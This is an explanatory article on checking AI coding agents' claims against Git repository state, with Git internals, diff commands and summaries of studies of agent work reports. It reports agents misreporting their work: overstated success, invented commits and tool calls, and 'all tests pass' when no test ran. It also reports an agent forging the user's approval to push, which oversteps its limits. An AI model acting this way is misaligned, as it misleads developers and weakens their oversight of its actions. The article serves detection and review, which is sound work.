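# Verifying changes made by AI coding agents from repository state

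## What do a repository and an agent's report each record?

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop, through software that carries out its requests. Developers use agents to fix bugs, add features and maintain programs. An agent usually ends a job by writing a short account of what it did, but this account is generated text and may be wrong. The edited files also remain, normally in a repository, which is a directory of project files and their recorded history. Anyone with a copy of the repository can compare the files before and after the agent's work without relying on the agent. Verifying an agent's changes from repository state means making this comparison and checking the agent's account against it.

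### From request to pull request

A session begins with a request in ordinary language, such as a developer's report that a program stops with a database error. The model cannot access the disk directly, so it issues a tool call, a structured request to read or edit a file, search the code or run a command. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result as text. The model then issues another call, and the loop sometimes continues for hundreds of steps. Most harnesses keep a transcript of the session, which contains the model's messages, its tool calls and their results.

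After the edits are made, the agent or the developer saves them in the repository as a commit, a stored version of the project with a short message. The agent also writes a closing message to the developer. This message, the commit message and any later description together make up the agent's work report. On a shared project, the commits then usually go into a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the project's main line. The pull request includes a description, and colleagues can read the changes and comment on them there. Opening a pull request commonly starts continuous integration (CI), a service that copies the proposed version to a separate machine, builds it and runs its tests. Some agents instead commit after every few edits, and many sessions never reach a pull request.

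Few developers watch the loop while it runs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, argue that the work report has therefore become the main account of what changed, both for developers who return to a task after handing it over and for other agents that resume it in a new session. In one example from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls that were supposed to create the tables at start-up, and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent checked its routine for creating tables and found that it discarded every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) because each began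 with a comment.

So the agent had made the edit but was wrong about its effect. Reading the files would have confirmed the edit, but it took a server restart to show that the claim about its effect was false.

### How Git stores a project

Most software projects keep their history with a program called Git, which holds a project in three places. The working tree is the ordinary files on disk, where an agent makes its edits. The staging area, or index, lists the files and contents for the next commit, and the command `git add` puts a file's current contents on that list. A commit then saves the list as a permanent snapshot. Cook points out in *Git from the inside out* that a user can make a dozen versions of a file and Git will record none of them unless the user adds them. Agents rewrite files often, but the commit holds only the version that someone staged, and the earlier drafts may survive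 only in the transcript.

The snapshots in the repository consist of three types of object. A fourth type, the tag, is used mainly to label releases. Git's documentation describes the first three as follows:

- A blob holds the contents of one file, without the file's name.
- A tree represents a directory. For each item in the directory it lists the name, the file type and the hash of the contents.
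- A commit holds the hash of the top-level tree, the hash of its parent commit or commits, an author and a committer with times, and a message.

Git names every object by a cryptographic hash of its type and contents. A hash function takes any sequence of bytes and returns a fixed-length number. Git usually writes this number as 40 hexadecimal digits and abbreviates it to the first seven or so. Two sequences of bytes give the same number if, and in practice only if, they are identical.

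Cook's essay uses a project small enough to check by hand. Its `data` directory contains `letter.txt`, which holds the letter a, and `number.txt`, which holds the digit 1. The user commits both files, changes the 1 to a 2, and commits again.

| Object | Hash at the first commit | Hash at the second commit |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of `letter.txt` | 2e65efe | 2e65efe |
| Contents of `number.txt` | 56a6051 | d8263ee |
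| The `data` directory | 0eed121 | 40b0318 |
| The top-level directory | ffe298c | ce72afb |
| The commit | 774b54a | f0af7e6 |

One line changed in one file, and four of the five hashes changed with it. Each object contains the hashes of the objects below it, so a new hash at the bottom forces new ones all the way up. With *H* for the hash function, and leaving out file types and lengths:

$$h_{\text{data}} = H(\text{letter.txt},\ h_{\text{letter}},\ \text{number.txt},\ h_{\text{number}})$$

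$$h_{\text{top}} = H(\text{data},\ h_{\text{data}})$$

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H(h_{\text{top}},\ h_{\text{parent}},\ \text{author},\ \text{committer},\ \text{times},\ \text{message})$$

The contents of `letter.txt` haven't changed, so its hash is the same and both snapshots refer to the same stored blob. Reusing blobs saves disk space while letting Git keep full snapshots. A commit that changes 2 files in a repository of 1,000 creates 2 new blobs and reuses the other 998.

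Anyone can check a Git hash without relying on Git. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter on Git's internals, gives the exact bytes of the object for a directory that contains a single file named `rose`: the word "tree", a space, the number 32, a null byte, the text "100644 rose", another null byte, and the 20 bytes of the file's own hash. The 32 is the number of bytes after the first null byte (11 + 1 + 20), and 100644 is the code for an ordinary file. Git compresses the object before storing it. Decompressing it and running the standard `sha1sum` program on the result gives the hash that Git uses as the object's name.

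A reviewer can check whether an agent changed any files by comparing top-level directory hashes. If the agent's commit has the same top-level hash as the base commit, the one the agent started from, then it changed no files, even if its message describes changes. Comparing the hashes of the commits themselves doesn't work, because a commit also includes names and dates. Cook notes that, for this reason, readers who type in her commands will get the same blob and tree hashes as she did but different commit hashes.

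Unlike these objects, a branch can change. It is a name, such as `main`, for a small file that contains one commit hash. Git overwrites that hash whenever someone adds a commit to the branch, and people and agents can also point the branch at a rewritten series of commits. The statement "the tests pass on `main`" can therefore be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. A commit hash such as f0af7e6 is a better label for evidence because it always identifies the same files.

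### How Git computes and displays a diff

GitHub's article *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a Git commit stores a snapshot of the repository rather than a diff, the line-by-line difference between two repository states. Reviewers usually read diffs rather than whole snapshots, and many people come to think of a commit as a diff. Git computes a diff when someone requests it, and can do so for any two snapshots, consecutive or not.

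Git starts the comparison at the two top-level trees and goes down only where hashes differ. In Cook's project the top-level hashes differ (ffe298c and ce72afb), so Git opens both versions of the directory. The hashes for `data` also differ, so it opens those too. The entries for `letter.txt` match, so Git skips the file without reading it. The entries for `number.txt` differ, so Git compares those two blobs line by line. The amount of work depends on how many paths changed and hardly at all on the size of the project.

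The output takes some practice to read. Cook's change from 1 to 2 looks like this in the format that the documentation of Git sets out:

```
diff --git a/data/number.txt b/data/number.txt
index 56a6051..d8263ee 100644
--- a/data/number.txt
+++ b/data/number.txt
@@ -1 +1 @@
-1
\ No newline at end of file
+2
\ No newline at end of file
```

The first line names the file, with `a/` for the old side and `b/` for the new. The `index` line gives the hashes of the old and new blobs, so a reader can fetch either version and check the diff against it. The `---` and `+++` lines repeat the file name for each side. The next part is a hunk, which is a run of changed lines and, in longer files, a few unchanged lines around them for context. Its header, between the `@@` signs, shows that the hunk covers one line of the old file and one line of the new, both starting at line 1. A missing count means one.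 A header with `-10,7 +10,8` would mean seven old lines and eight new ones, both starting at line 10. Below the header, a minus sign marks a line found only in the old version, a plus sign marks one found only in the new, and a space marks one found in both. The format has no sign for "modified", so a changed digit appears as a removed line and an added line. The two lines with a backslash mean that neither version ends with a line break.

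The output also depends on which two states the command compares. Plain `git diff` compares the working tree with the staging area. In a Git tutorial, a user adds a line to a file and stages it, and the command then prints nothing, although the line has not been committed. `git diff HEAD` compares the working tree with the latest commit, and `git diff --cached` compares the staging area with the latest commit. If an agent made five commits in a session, none of these commands shows all of its work, and the reviewer has to name the base commit. All three also omit any file that the agent created and nobody added, because Git does not search for files that have not been added, according to an older Git tutorial.

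A repository stores the contents of each snapshot, but a diff tool has to infer how the lines of one correspond to the lines of another. Suppose a file contains the lines A and B, and a new version contains B and A. A diff can show A removed from the top and added at the bottom, or B removed from the bottom and added at the top. Both turn the old file into the new one, and the stored data doesn't record which line moved. Git's *diff-algorithm-option* page lists four methods of matching lines: Myers, the default, which is a basic greedy method; "minimal", which spends extra time to find the smallest possible diff; "patience"; and "histogram". These methods can produce different hunks from the same pair of files.

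Renames involve more guesswork because Git doesn't record them. A renamed file first appears as one deletion and one addition, which Git then tries to pair up. Git first pairs files with identical hashes, as GitHub explains. It then scores each remaining added file against each remaining deleted file by the share of lines they have in common, and by default anything above 50% counts as a possible rename. This takes many comparisons when there are many files, so Git skips the scoring above a set limit, and users can turn it off.

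A shortcut in the procedure can even match a deleted file to the wrong new file. In an example from Git's documentation, someone deletes `docs/ext.txt` and adds both `docs/config/ext.txt` and `docs/ext.md`. If `docs/config/ext.txt` is similar enough to the deleted file, Git labels it the renamed file because the file names match, without checking whether `docs/ext.md` is more similar. So when an agent reports that it renamed a file, a reviewer can use the repository to confirm that the old path is gone and the new one exists, and to measure how much text the two files share. The "rename" label in the diff is not further evidence, because Git infers it from those same facts.

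### What makes a record independent of the model

A model-independent record is evidence that anyone can recompute from stored data without relying at any step on a model's description of that data. The data must be fixed, which a commit hash achieves, and there must be a stated procedure that returns the same answer to everyone who runs it. For example, "In commit f0af7e6, the file `data/number.txt` contains the digit 2" meets these requirements.

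A file can be evidence independent of the agent's report even if the agent wrote the file. Whether it contains a given line does not depend on what the agent says about it, which is all the definition requires. If an agent reports that it added a check for empty passwords and the file has no such check, the file shows that the report is wrong.

This protection is narrow because a repository can also store the agent's claims. Suppose the agent adds a code comment stating that a function rejects empty passwords. The comment's presence in the file is a model-independent fact, but what it says about the function is still only the agent's claim. The same is true of commit messages. Git hashes the message along with the rest of the commit, so nobody can change the message without changing the hash, but the hash is not evidence that the message is true. A commit message therefore belongs to the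 work report, even though it is stored in the repository.

A diff counts as evidence from the repository if the two commits and the diff settings are stated, since another matching method may divide the same changes into different hunks. The contents of the two snapshots are a more reliable record, and a reviewer who doubts a diff can check them directly. A second model's opinion of the diff does not count as evidence from the repository, even if that model read the diff carefully.

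### Four sources of evidence

Someone checking an agent's work can use the agent's report, the transcript, the repository state, and the results of rerunning the code. These sources differ in who writes them and what they can establish.

| Source | Who or what writes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work report | The model | Which claims the agent made | Whether the claims are true |
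| Transcript | The harness, which logs the model's messages and the output of its commands | Which commands ran, in what order, and what they printed | Whether the files changed afterwards |
| Repository state | The agent's edits supply the contents; Git computes the hashes | Which files, lines and commits exist, and how they differ from the base commit | Whether anyone ran the code, and whether it works |
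| Re-execution | Programs on a reviewer's or CI machine, working from a named commit | How that commit behaves under those commands and conditions | Behaviour that no command exercised |

The transcript contains tool results, which come from programs, and messages, which come from the model. The tool results are often the only evidence that a test ran. The messages deserve no more trust than the final report. A message such as "I have now confirmed that all tests pass" may appear a few lines below output that contradicts it.

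Some claims can be checked only by comparing the delivered files with the log of the agent's actions. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build and improve other agents, compared each builder's final report with the logged actions, the delivered files and the feedback the builder had received during development. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, reported that the final version of its repository-repair program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. Neither source was enough to reveal this, because the file doesn't record what ran, and a log of successful runs would by itself have seemed to support the claim.

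Other claims are not about the files. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two benchmark tasks had scored zero in every round, but its development record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. A code diff cannot be used to check this claim, but the stored scores show that it is false.

Yang and colleagues conclude that, as a rule, evidence must match a claim's object, its conditions and the state of the work at the time. A test that passed on an earlier draft does not support a claim about the final one. Sometimes no available record meets this standard. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had disputed and that the agents had then admitted or corrected. For 56 of these, the records still did not establish the relevant state of the work, so the claims are unsupported but not necessarily false.

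Re-execution fills part of the gap, because a reviewer can choose the commit and the conditions rather than relying on what the agent ran. CI does this for each pull request. Programs produce its results, but the agent may have written the tests they run. Side effects outside the tracked files, such as a write to a live database, may also not recur on a fresh machine. In the case of the missing tables, the user found the problem by restarting the server. The repository would have confirmed that the agent had added its start-up calls, and a patient reader might have noticed that the routine behind them discarded its own SQL.

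## How often do agents' reports disagree with their work?

Yang and colleagues collected disputed claims from SWE-chat and were able to classify 339 of them by comparing each agent's report with its records.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent pushed a merge to the main repository and reported "Done". The user's pull request followed a branch in a contributor's copy, so it hadn't changed. |
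| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported that the list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. It had added 4, which makes 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although nothing it had observed singled that component out. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was already on a pull request. The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |

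Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. Far more often, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved, as with the start-up calls for the missing tables. In 110 cases it reported a job as complete when a required part was missing, and in another 71 the program failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. One agent, for example, raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious security finding. But the search page still requested 100 results each time, so it never used the new default.

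In another 56 claims, agents treated an intermediate result as proof of something larger. For example, an agent rebuilt a plugin and started it in 19 milliseconds in a test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

The 69.3% is a share of complaints and may not hold for unfaithful claims in general. A case counted only if the user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it, and users are more likely to notice a program that still hangs than a wrong count in a report. Complaints took an average of 4.3 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity to settle after the first challenge, though half took under six minutes.

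### Unfaithful claims in ordinary reports

Yang and colleagues also measured how often such claims appear in reports that nobody had disputed. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 that described actual work. One author compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not just because a test was missing.

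By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 two, and 57 three or more. These figures describe the sample and are not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. The sessions come from public repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work, and company projects may differ. Claims that could not be settled did not count against a report, which lowers the percentage.

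Yang and colleagues used the same annotations to test FaithDetector, an AI judge (a language model that decides whether a report is sound) they built with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives a report and the transcript that came before it, picks out the claims it can check, compares each one with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

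FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple request. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags. Macro-F1 is the average of two such scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{88.91 + 97.21}{2} = 93.06$$

The average slightly overstates how well the detector finds unfaithful claims, because most claims are faithful and easy to pass. The published rates work out to 484 unfaithful claims among the 2,356 in the test, or about one in five. FaithDetector caught 421 of them, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms. The simple request caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

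In one case, only FaithDetector caught a false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The saved code had a "Load more" button instead. In one of its false alarms, the detector flagged a report that the command `npm install` had generated a particular file, because the agent hadn't confirmed this afterwards. The command normally does generate that file. According to the paper, its annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case the detector's scores are too high.

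### Descriptions of pull requests

A much larger study looked at the descriptions that agents attach to pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents, all from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests on GitHub. People could not read that many, so a formula scored each description:

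$$s = 0.3\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{file}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{task}}$$

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file part measures whether the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. The task part measures whether the wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues gave the file part the most weight because it is the most concrete. Of the 23,247 pull requests, 406 (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which they counted as strongly inconsistent with the code.

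The weights decide which mismatches matter. Suppose that each part is worth 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A description that mentions new tests when no test file changed, but is otherwise in order, gets

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.60$$

and falls just below the line. A one-sentence description of an enormous change, with the right file types and the right label, gets

$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.70$$

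and passes. Intermediate values wouldn't help to catch it, since a scope mismatch alone can never bring the score below 0.70. The file-type mismatch, for its part, falls below the line by only 0.01. When Gong and colleagues chose the threshold again on five subsets of their data, it averaged 0.606 with a standard deviation of 0.008. At 0.60 or lower, a pull request whose only fault was a file-type mismatch would pass.

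The formula also doesn't account for what the code does. If an agent claims to have added a check for empty passwords, but the diff contains only an unrelated edit to the same kind of file, all three parts can still match.

Two people classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. The most common type, at 45.4%, was phantom changes, which the description claims but the diff does not contain. In 22.0% the description understated the scope of the change, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or incomplete. These percentages are shares of the 432, not of the 406 pull requests that the score flagged. The 432 came from a pool of 974, 374 of which were included only because the score had flagged them. The mix of types therefore leans towards those the score is good at finding.

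Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. The other four agents' acceptance rates work out to about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest.

Some of the flagged pull requests may have been unfinished, and maintainers would reject an empty pull request however honest its description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Flagged pull requests still had lower acceptance in a statistical model that allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. The researchers don't claim that the descriptions caused this.

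The figures for merge time are weaker. Flagged pull requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge, against 16.0 for the others. But the breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that merged, and its averages imply a mean of about 34 hours. The other three seem to have been so slow that they account for the difference.

### Why the 1.7% is hard to correct

Gong and colleagues tested their score on 600 pull requests that two of them had read and labelled. Only clear misalignment counted as inconsistent. The score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. These figures fit a tally of 42 misaligned pull requests and 31 flagged by the score, with 23 in both groups.

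It is tempting to use these figures to correct the 1.7%. Multiplying by the precision takes out the false alarms, and dividing by the recall puts back the misses:

$$1.7\% \times \frac{0.742}{0.548} \approx 2.3\%$$

This doesn't work because the 600 pull requests weren't a simple random sample. They were a stratified sample, drawn separately from groups defined by agent, type of task and range of score. Flagged pull requests made up about 5% of the sample but only 1.7% of the full set, and recall depends on that proportion.

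A different calculation from the same tally gives a very different corrected figure, about 4.6%. The score passed 569 pull requests in the sample, of which 19 were misaligned, and this calculation applies that rate to all 22,841 that it passed in the full set. There is no good reason to prefer this figure either, because the sample may also contain too many or too few pull requests from each score range above the threshold. A sound estimate would weight every score range by its share of the full set. Gong and colleagues also chose the 0.61 threshold because it gave the best F1 on labelled data, so the score may do somewhat worse on new pull requests.

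### Why 1.7% and 37% do not conflict

Even after a perfect correction, the 1.7% from Gong and colleagues would differ from the 37% from Yang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues studied reports written at the end of a session, which may cover tests, causes, deployments and whether the user's problem has gone away. They checked individual claims against the transcript and counted a report if it contained even one bad claim. Gong and colleagues studied pull request descriptions, which are mostly about code. They used a formula to compare each description with broad features of the diff, and it flagged only descriptions that fitted badly overall.

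The missing tables show how much these standards differ. If the agent had described its work in a pull request, it would have mentioned the new start-up calls, and the diff would have contained them. The description would very likely have passed, although the claim that mattered to the user was false. Conversely, a placeholder description may contain no false claim, so it would not count as unfaithful under Yang and colleagues' definition, but it can get a very low score from the formula.

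Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, got a more reassuring result from the same AIDev data. They compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The descriptions and diffs had few words in common, as expected for prose and code, so they also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people with another. By this measure, agents describe their changes about as well as people do.

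That is a fair comparison with people, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, and 291 of the 406 pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged were never merged. Embeddings also reflect a text's subject, so a description of a new password check can score well against a diff that edits the login code without adding one. Gong and colleagues tried embeddings from a different model as an alternative to their formula. That method flagged 60% of all pull requests as strongly inconsistent, and only about 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. If similarity can't pick out the bad descriptions, we can't infer much from a high average about how many there are.

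### What reports leave out

A report can contain only true claims and still leave out most of what the agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured what share of an agent's actions its final message mentions, using 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat. They extracted the claims from each message and matched them to the log of tool calls, by file name or command where possible and otherwise with a language model. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

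That figure is low partly because the method could match each claim to only one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims, so the report could cover at most 7% of the actions. If an agent opens ten configuration files and reports that it read them, nine of those actions count as omitted. Readers wouldn't want a report that listed all 59 actions, and many actions, such as reading a file, don't appear in the diff.

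A second test depended less on matching claims one by one. A language model saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. Compared with the log, this list scored an F1 of 0.20, so a reader who has only the report can recover roughly a fifth of the log. Missing actions are also a weak warning sign, because reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

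Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier in the session. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow the order of the work. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work, with a correlation of 0.55 over 2,327 sessions. This doesn't prove that agents reported planned steps as finished, because the comparison used only six broad types of action and four claims are too few to show much about order.

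In their study, a language model judged whether the log supported each claim and found no support for 35.3% of them. This does not confirm the 37%, which is a share of reports rather than claims. The model's judgments also failed the study's own validation. On 99 claims that a person judged as well, they matched the person's only 56% of the time and were usually more lenient towards the agent. Their paper reports the 35.3% but draws no conclusion from it.

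The claims judged by hand are more informative. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but its log showed commands that inspected an existing CI run and none that would open a pull request.

### How a false report comes about

Evdokimova, a product manager at a company that makes a coding agent, gathered bug reports about several products from public issue trackers. Some include enough detail to trace why an agent announced something that never happened. Each report describes the experience of a single user or team, and she did not try to measure how common such experiences are. Her company also sells a tool that displays the evidence she recommends checking.

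Some false reports describe a tool call that the model never made. If the model writes a command as ordinary text, the harness doesn't run it, but the model may continue as though it had seen a successful result. In May 2026, a user of Anthropic's Claude Code reported this problem (issue 63870 on its tracker). The agent had printed its commands for committing, pushing and merging as plain text, and the session log had no results for any of them. In a June report (issue 67847), the model claimed to have added a note to a file and quoted the note, but its response contained no tool call. The user found out when a real `git commit` returned a message that there was nothing to commit.

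In April 2026, a reviewing agent based on OpenAI's Codex reported a commit and a follow-up pull request (issue 19520), according to the copy of Evdokimova's article that her employer, Explyt, publishes. The user could not find the commit hashes it cited on the server or in any local copy, and the tool it claimed to have used for the pull request did not exist. In August, a Claude Code user reported that the model had written an approval in the user's name, inside its own message, and then tried to push based on that approval (issue 89765). The harness stopped the push by asking for permission first.

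In other cases the agent does run a command, but the command reports success without doing anything. Microsoft (2026) describes a tool that lets its Copilot agent run a project's tests through a program called CTest and adjust the code until they pass. In April 2026 a user reported that Copilot had called this tool with a test name that matched no test (issue 4915 of Microsoft's CMake extension). CTest ran zero tests and returned exit code 0, which conventionally means that a program succeeded. Copilot then told the user that all tests passed.

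The maintainers found that CTest returns 0 both when every test passes and when no test matches, so the agent could not tell from the exit code which had happened. They fixed the tool. This failure is harder to catch than an invented commit because the transcript shows a real command that succeeded. A reviewer who checked only the exit code would have made the same mistake as the agent, but checking the number of tests run would have revealed it. Evdokimova found a similar case on Windows, where a copy command failed silently and the agent reported the file as saved.

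Errors can also enter after the agent stops working, because some harnesses automatically generate a session summary that may not match the last thing that happened. In August 2026, a Codex user reported that the agent had asked for permission to test whether a computer's display recovered after sleep (issue 41626). The user never gave permission, but the summary later listed the test as passed and the task as complete.

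Reports can also understate what an agent did. Another Codex user described an agent that committed its files correctly and then listed them as uncommitted in its final message (issue 22219). The repository had no uncommitted changes at the time.

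## How is an agent's claim checked against the repository?

A reviewer can check most claims about files and commits with a few Git commands. The developer has to save some of the evidence before the agent starts, because afterwards her own unfinished edits may look the same as the agent's.

In an invented example, a developer keeps a small Python program for a shop. The file `pricing.py` defines a function called `get_price`, which other files call. She asks an agent to rename the function to `fetch_price`. The agent reports, "Renamed `get_price` to `fetch_price`, updated all 12 callers and committed the change as 9e2b5d1. All tests pass." A caller is a line of code that runs the function, and any caller that still uses the old name will fail.

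### Before the agent starts

The developer first records where she is working and what she has left unfinished:

```
$ git rev-parse --show-toplevel
/home/ana/shop
$ git rev-parse --short HEAD
4c1e9a7
$ git status --short --branch --untracked-files=all --ignored
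## rename-price
 M pricing.py
?? notes.txt
!! .env
```

The output gives the top directory of the working tree, the branch and the current commit, 4c1e9a7, which becomes the base commit. According to Git's manual, an `M` in the second column of the status codes marks an unstaged edit, `??` marks an untracked file (one that nobody has added to Git), and `!!` marks a file that the project's settings tell Git to ignore. The developer was halfway through changing a tax rate in `pricing.py` and had left some notes in the working tree.

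The long options are worth using because, by default, Git lists a new directory as a single entry, without the files inside it, and leaves out ignored files. A user's configuration can also turn off the listing of untracked files altogether.

This list has names but no contents, so it won't help if the agent also edits `pricing.py`. For that the developer needs a snapshot of the whole directory, which `git write-tree` can store as a tree object. According to the manual page from Git (2023), the command builds the tree from the staging area, so it captures the files on disk only if someone has updated the staging area to match them. Staging everything would disturb whatever she had picked for her next commit. She therefore works on a copy of the staging area, which Git normally keeps in `.git/index`:

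```
$ cp .git/index /tmp/before
$ GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/before git add -A
$ GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/before git write-tree
b3d07f2
```

The `GIT_INDEX_FILE` setting makes Git use the copy for that one command, and `git add -A` records every new, changed or deleted file in it, except ignored ones. The output above shows the tree's short hash. The developer saves both hashes, 4c1e9a7 and b3d07f2, somewhere the agent can't edit. If she committed all her own work first, she could skip the snapshot because the base commit would contain that work.

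### After the agent finishes

She repeats the first commands and looks for the commit that the agent named:

```
$ git rev-parse --show-toplevel
/home/ana/shop
$ git status --short --branch --untracked-files=all --ignored
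## rename-price
?? notes.txt
?? rename_calls.py
!! .env
$ git rev-parse --short "9e2b5d1^{commit}"
9e2b5d1
$ git log --oneline 4c1e9a7..HEAD
9e2b5d1 (HEAD -> rename-price) Rename get_price to fetch_price
```

The directory and branch are unchanged, the commit exists, and it is the only one since the base commit. The `^{commit}` suffix matters when an agent quotes a full hash. Git's manual recommends it because `git rev-parse --verify` alone checks only that the text can be turned into a hash, so an invented 40-digit number would pass.

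Two things in the status list have changed. There is a new untracked file, `rename_calls.py`, a script that the agent wrote for the job and never added. And `pricing.py` is no longer listed as modified, although the developer never committed her tax change. Comparing the latest commit with the base commit shows where it went:

```
$ git diff --stat 4c1e9a7 HEAD
 cart.py     | 6 +++---
 checkout.py | 6 +++---
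 invoice.py  | 4 ++--
 pricing.py  | 4 ++--
 4 files changed, 10 insertions(+), 10 deletions(-)
```

These figures count each changed line twice, so the 4 beside `pricing.py` means two changed lines, the function's definition and the tax rate. The agent had run `git commit -a`, which commits every edited file that Git tracks, so the commit included the developer's unfinished change to the tax rate. Anyone who read only this diff would think the agent had made that change.

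A second snapshot separates the two edits:

```
$ cp .git/index /tmp/after
$ GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/after git add -A
$ GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/after git write-tree
e81c6a4
$ git diff --stat b3d07f2 e81c6a4
 cart.py         | 6 +++---
 checkout.py     | 6 +++---
 invoice.py      | 4 ++--
 pricing.py      | 2 +-
 rename_calls.py | 9 +++++++++
 5 files changed, 18 insertions(+), 9 deletions(-)
```

The diff now shows one changed line in `pricing.py`. The new tax rate was already in the first snapshot, so the diff omits it, along with the unchanged `notes.txt`. The leftover script appears even though no commit contains it. This works because, according to Git's manual, `git diff` can compare any two trees as well as any two commits. If the tree hashes had matched, there would have been no net change, except possibly to ignored files.

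The snapshots show when an edit appeared but not who made it. If the developer keeps typing while the agent works, or her editor reformats files on save, those edits also fall between the snapshots. A bigger gap is that the snapshots miss changes to ignored files. An agent might change a file like `.env`, which often holds passwords and local settings, to get a program to start. Neither the status list nor the diffs above would show the change, so the developer would need to have saved a checksum of the file beforehand to catch it. Agents can also set edits aside with `git stash`, which removes them from the working tree without putting them on the branch. `git status --show-stash` shows the number of stashes.

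### What each comparison leaves out

Most of the comparisons that a reviewer might try first would have printed nothing at this point.

| Command | What it compares | Output in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | Staging area and working tree | Nothing | Staged edits, committed edits, untracked files |
| `git diff --cached` | Latest commit and staging area | Nothing | Unstaged edits, committed edits, untracked files |
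| `git diff HEAD` | Latest commit and working tree | Nothing | Committed edits, untracked files |
| `git diff 4c1e9a7` | Base commit and working tree | 10 changed lines in 4 files | Untracked files |
| `git diff 4c1e9a7 HEAD` | Base commit and latest commit | The same 10 lines | Uncommitted edits, untracked files |
| `git diff b3d07f2 e81c6a4` | The two snapshots | 9 changed lines in 4 files, and 1 new file | Ignored files |

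A reviewer should expect an empty `git diff` if the agent has committed its changes as claimed, but she would also see one if the agent had done nothing.

Every command in the table compares two endpoints and does not show the intermediate changes. If an agent commits a file containing a password and deletes the password in its next commit, the diff from base to latest commit won't show the password, but it is still in the history, and anyone who receives the branch receives it too. `git log -p 4c1e9a7..HEAD` would reveal the password because it prints the changes commit by commit.

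Comparing branches gets harder once the main branch has moved. While the agent was working, say, a colleague added this line to `shipping.py` and committed it to `main`:

```
cost = pricing.get_price(item) + fee
```

`git diff main..rename-price`, with two dots, compares the latest versions of the two branches. If a colleague added a line to `main` after the branches diverged, the agent's branch doesn't have it, so the diff marks it with a minus sign, as though the agent had deleted it. With three dots, `git diff main...rename-price` compares the agent's branch with the commit where the branches diverged. It leaves out the colleague's line and shows only what changed on the agent's branch, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

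But the colleague's line still calls `get_price`. Git would merge the branches without a conflict, because the two people edited different files, and the merged program would fail whenever it calculated a shipping cost. The three-dot diff omits the colleague's line, and the two-dot diff shows it as if it had been deleted, which a reviewer would probably dismiss. It is safer to search `main` for the old name as well, or to make a trial merge and search that.

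A three-dot diff can't replace recording the base commit, because it would include any commits the developer made on the branch before calling the agent. But if the agent merges `main` into its branch partway through, the diff from the base commit includes colleagues' work, while the three-dot diff doesn't.

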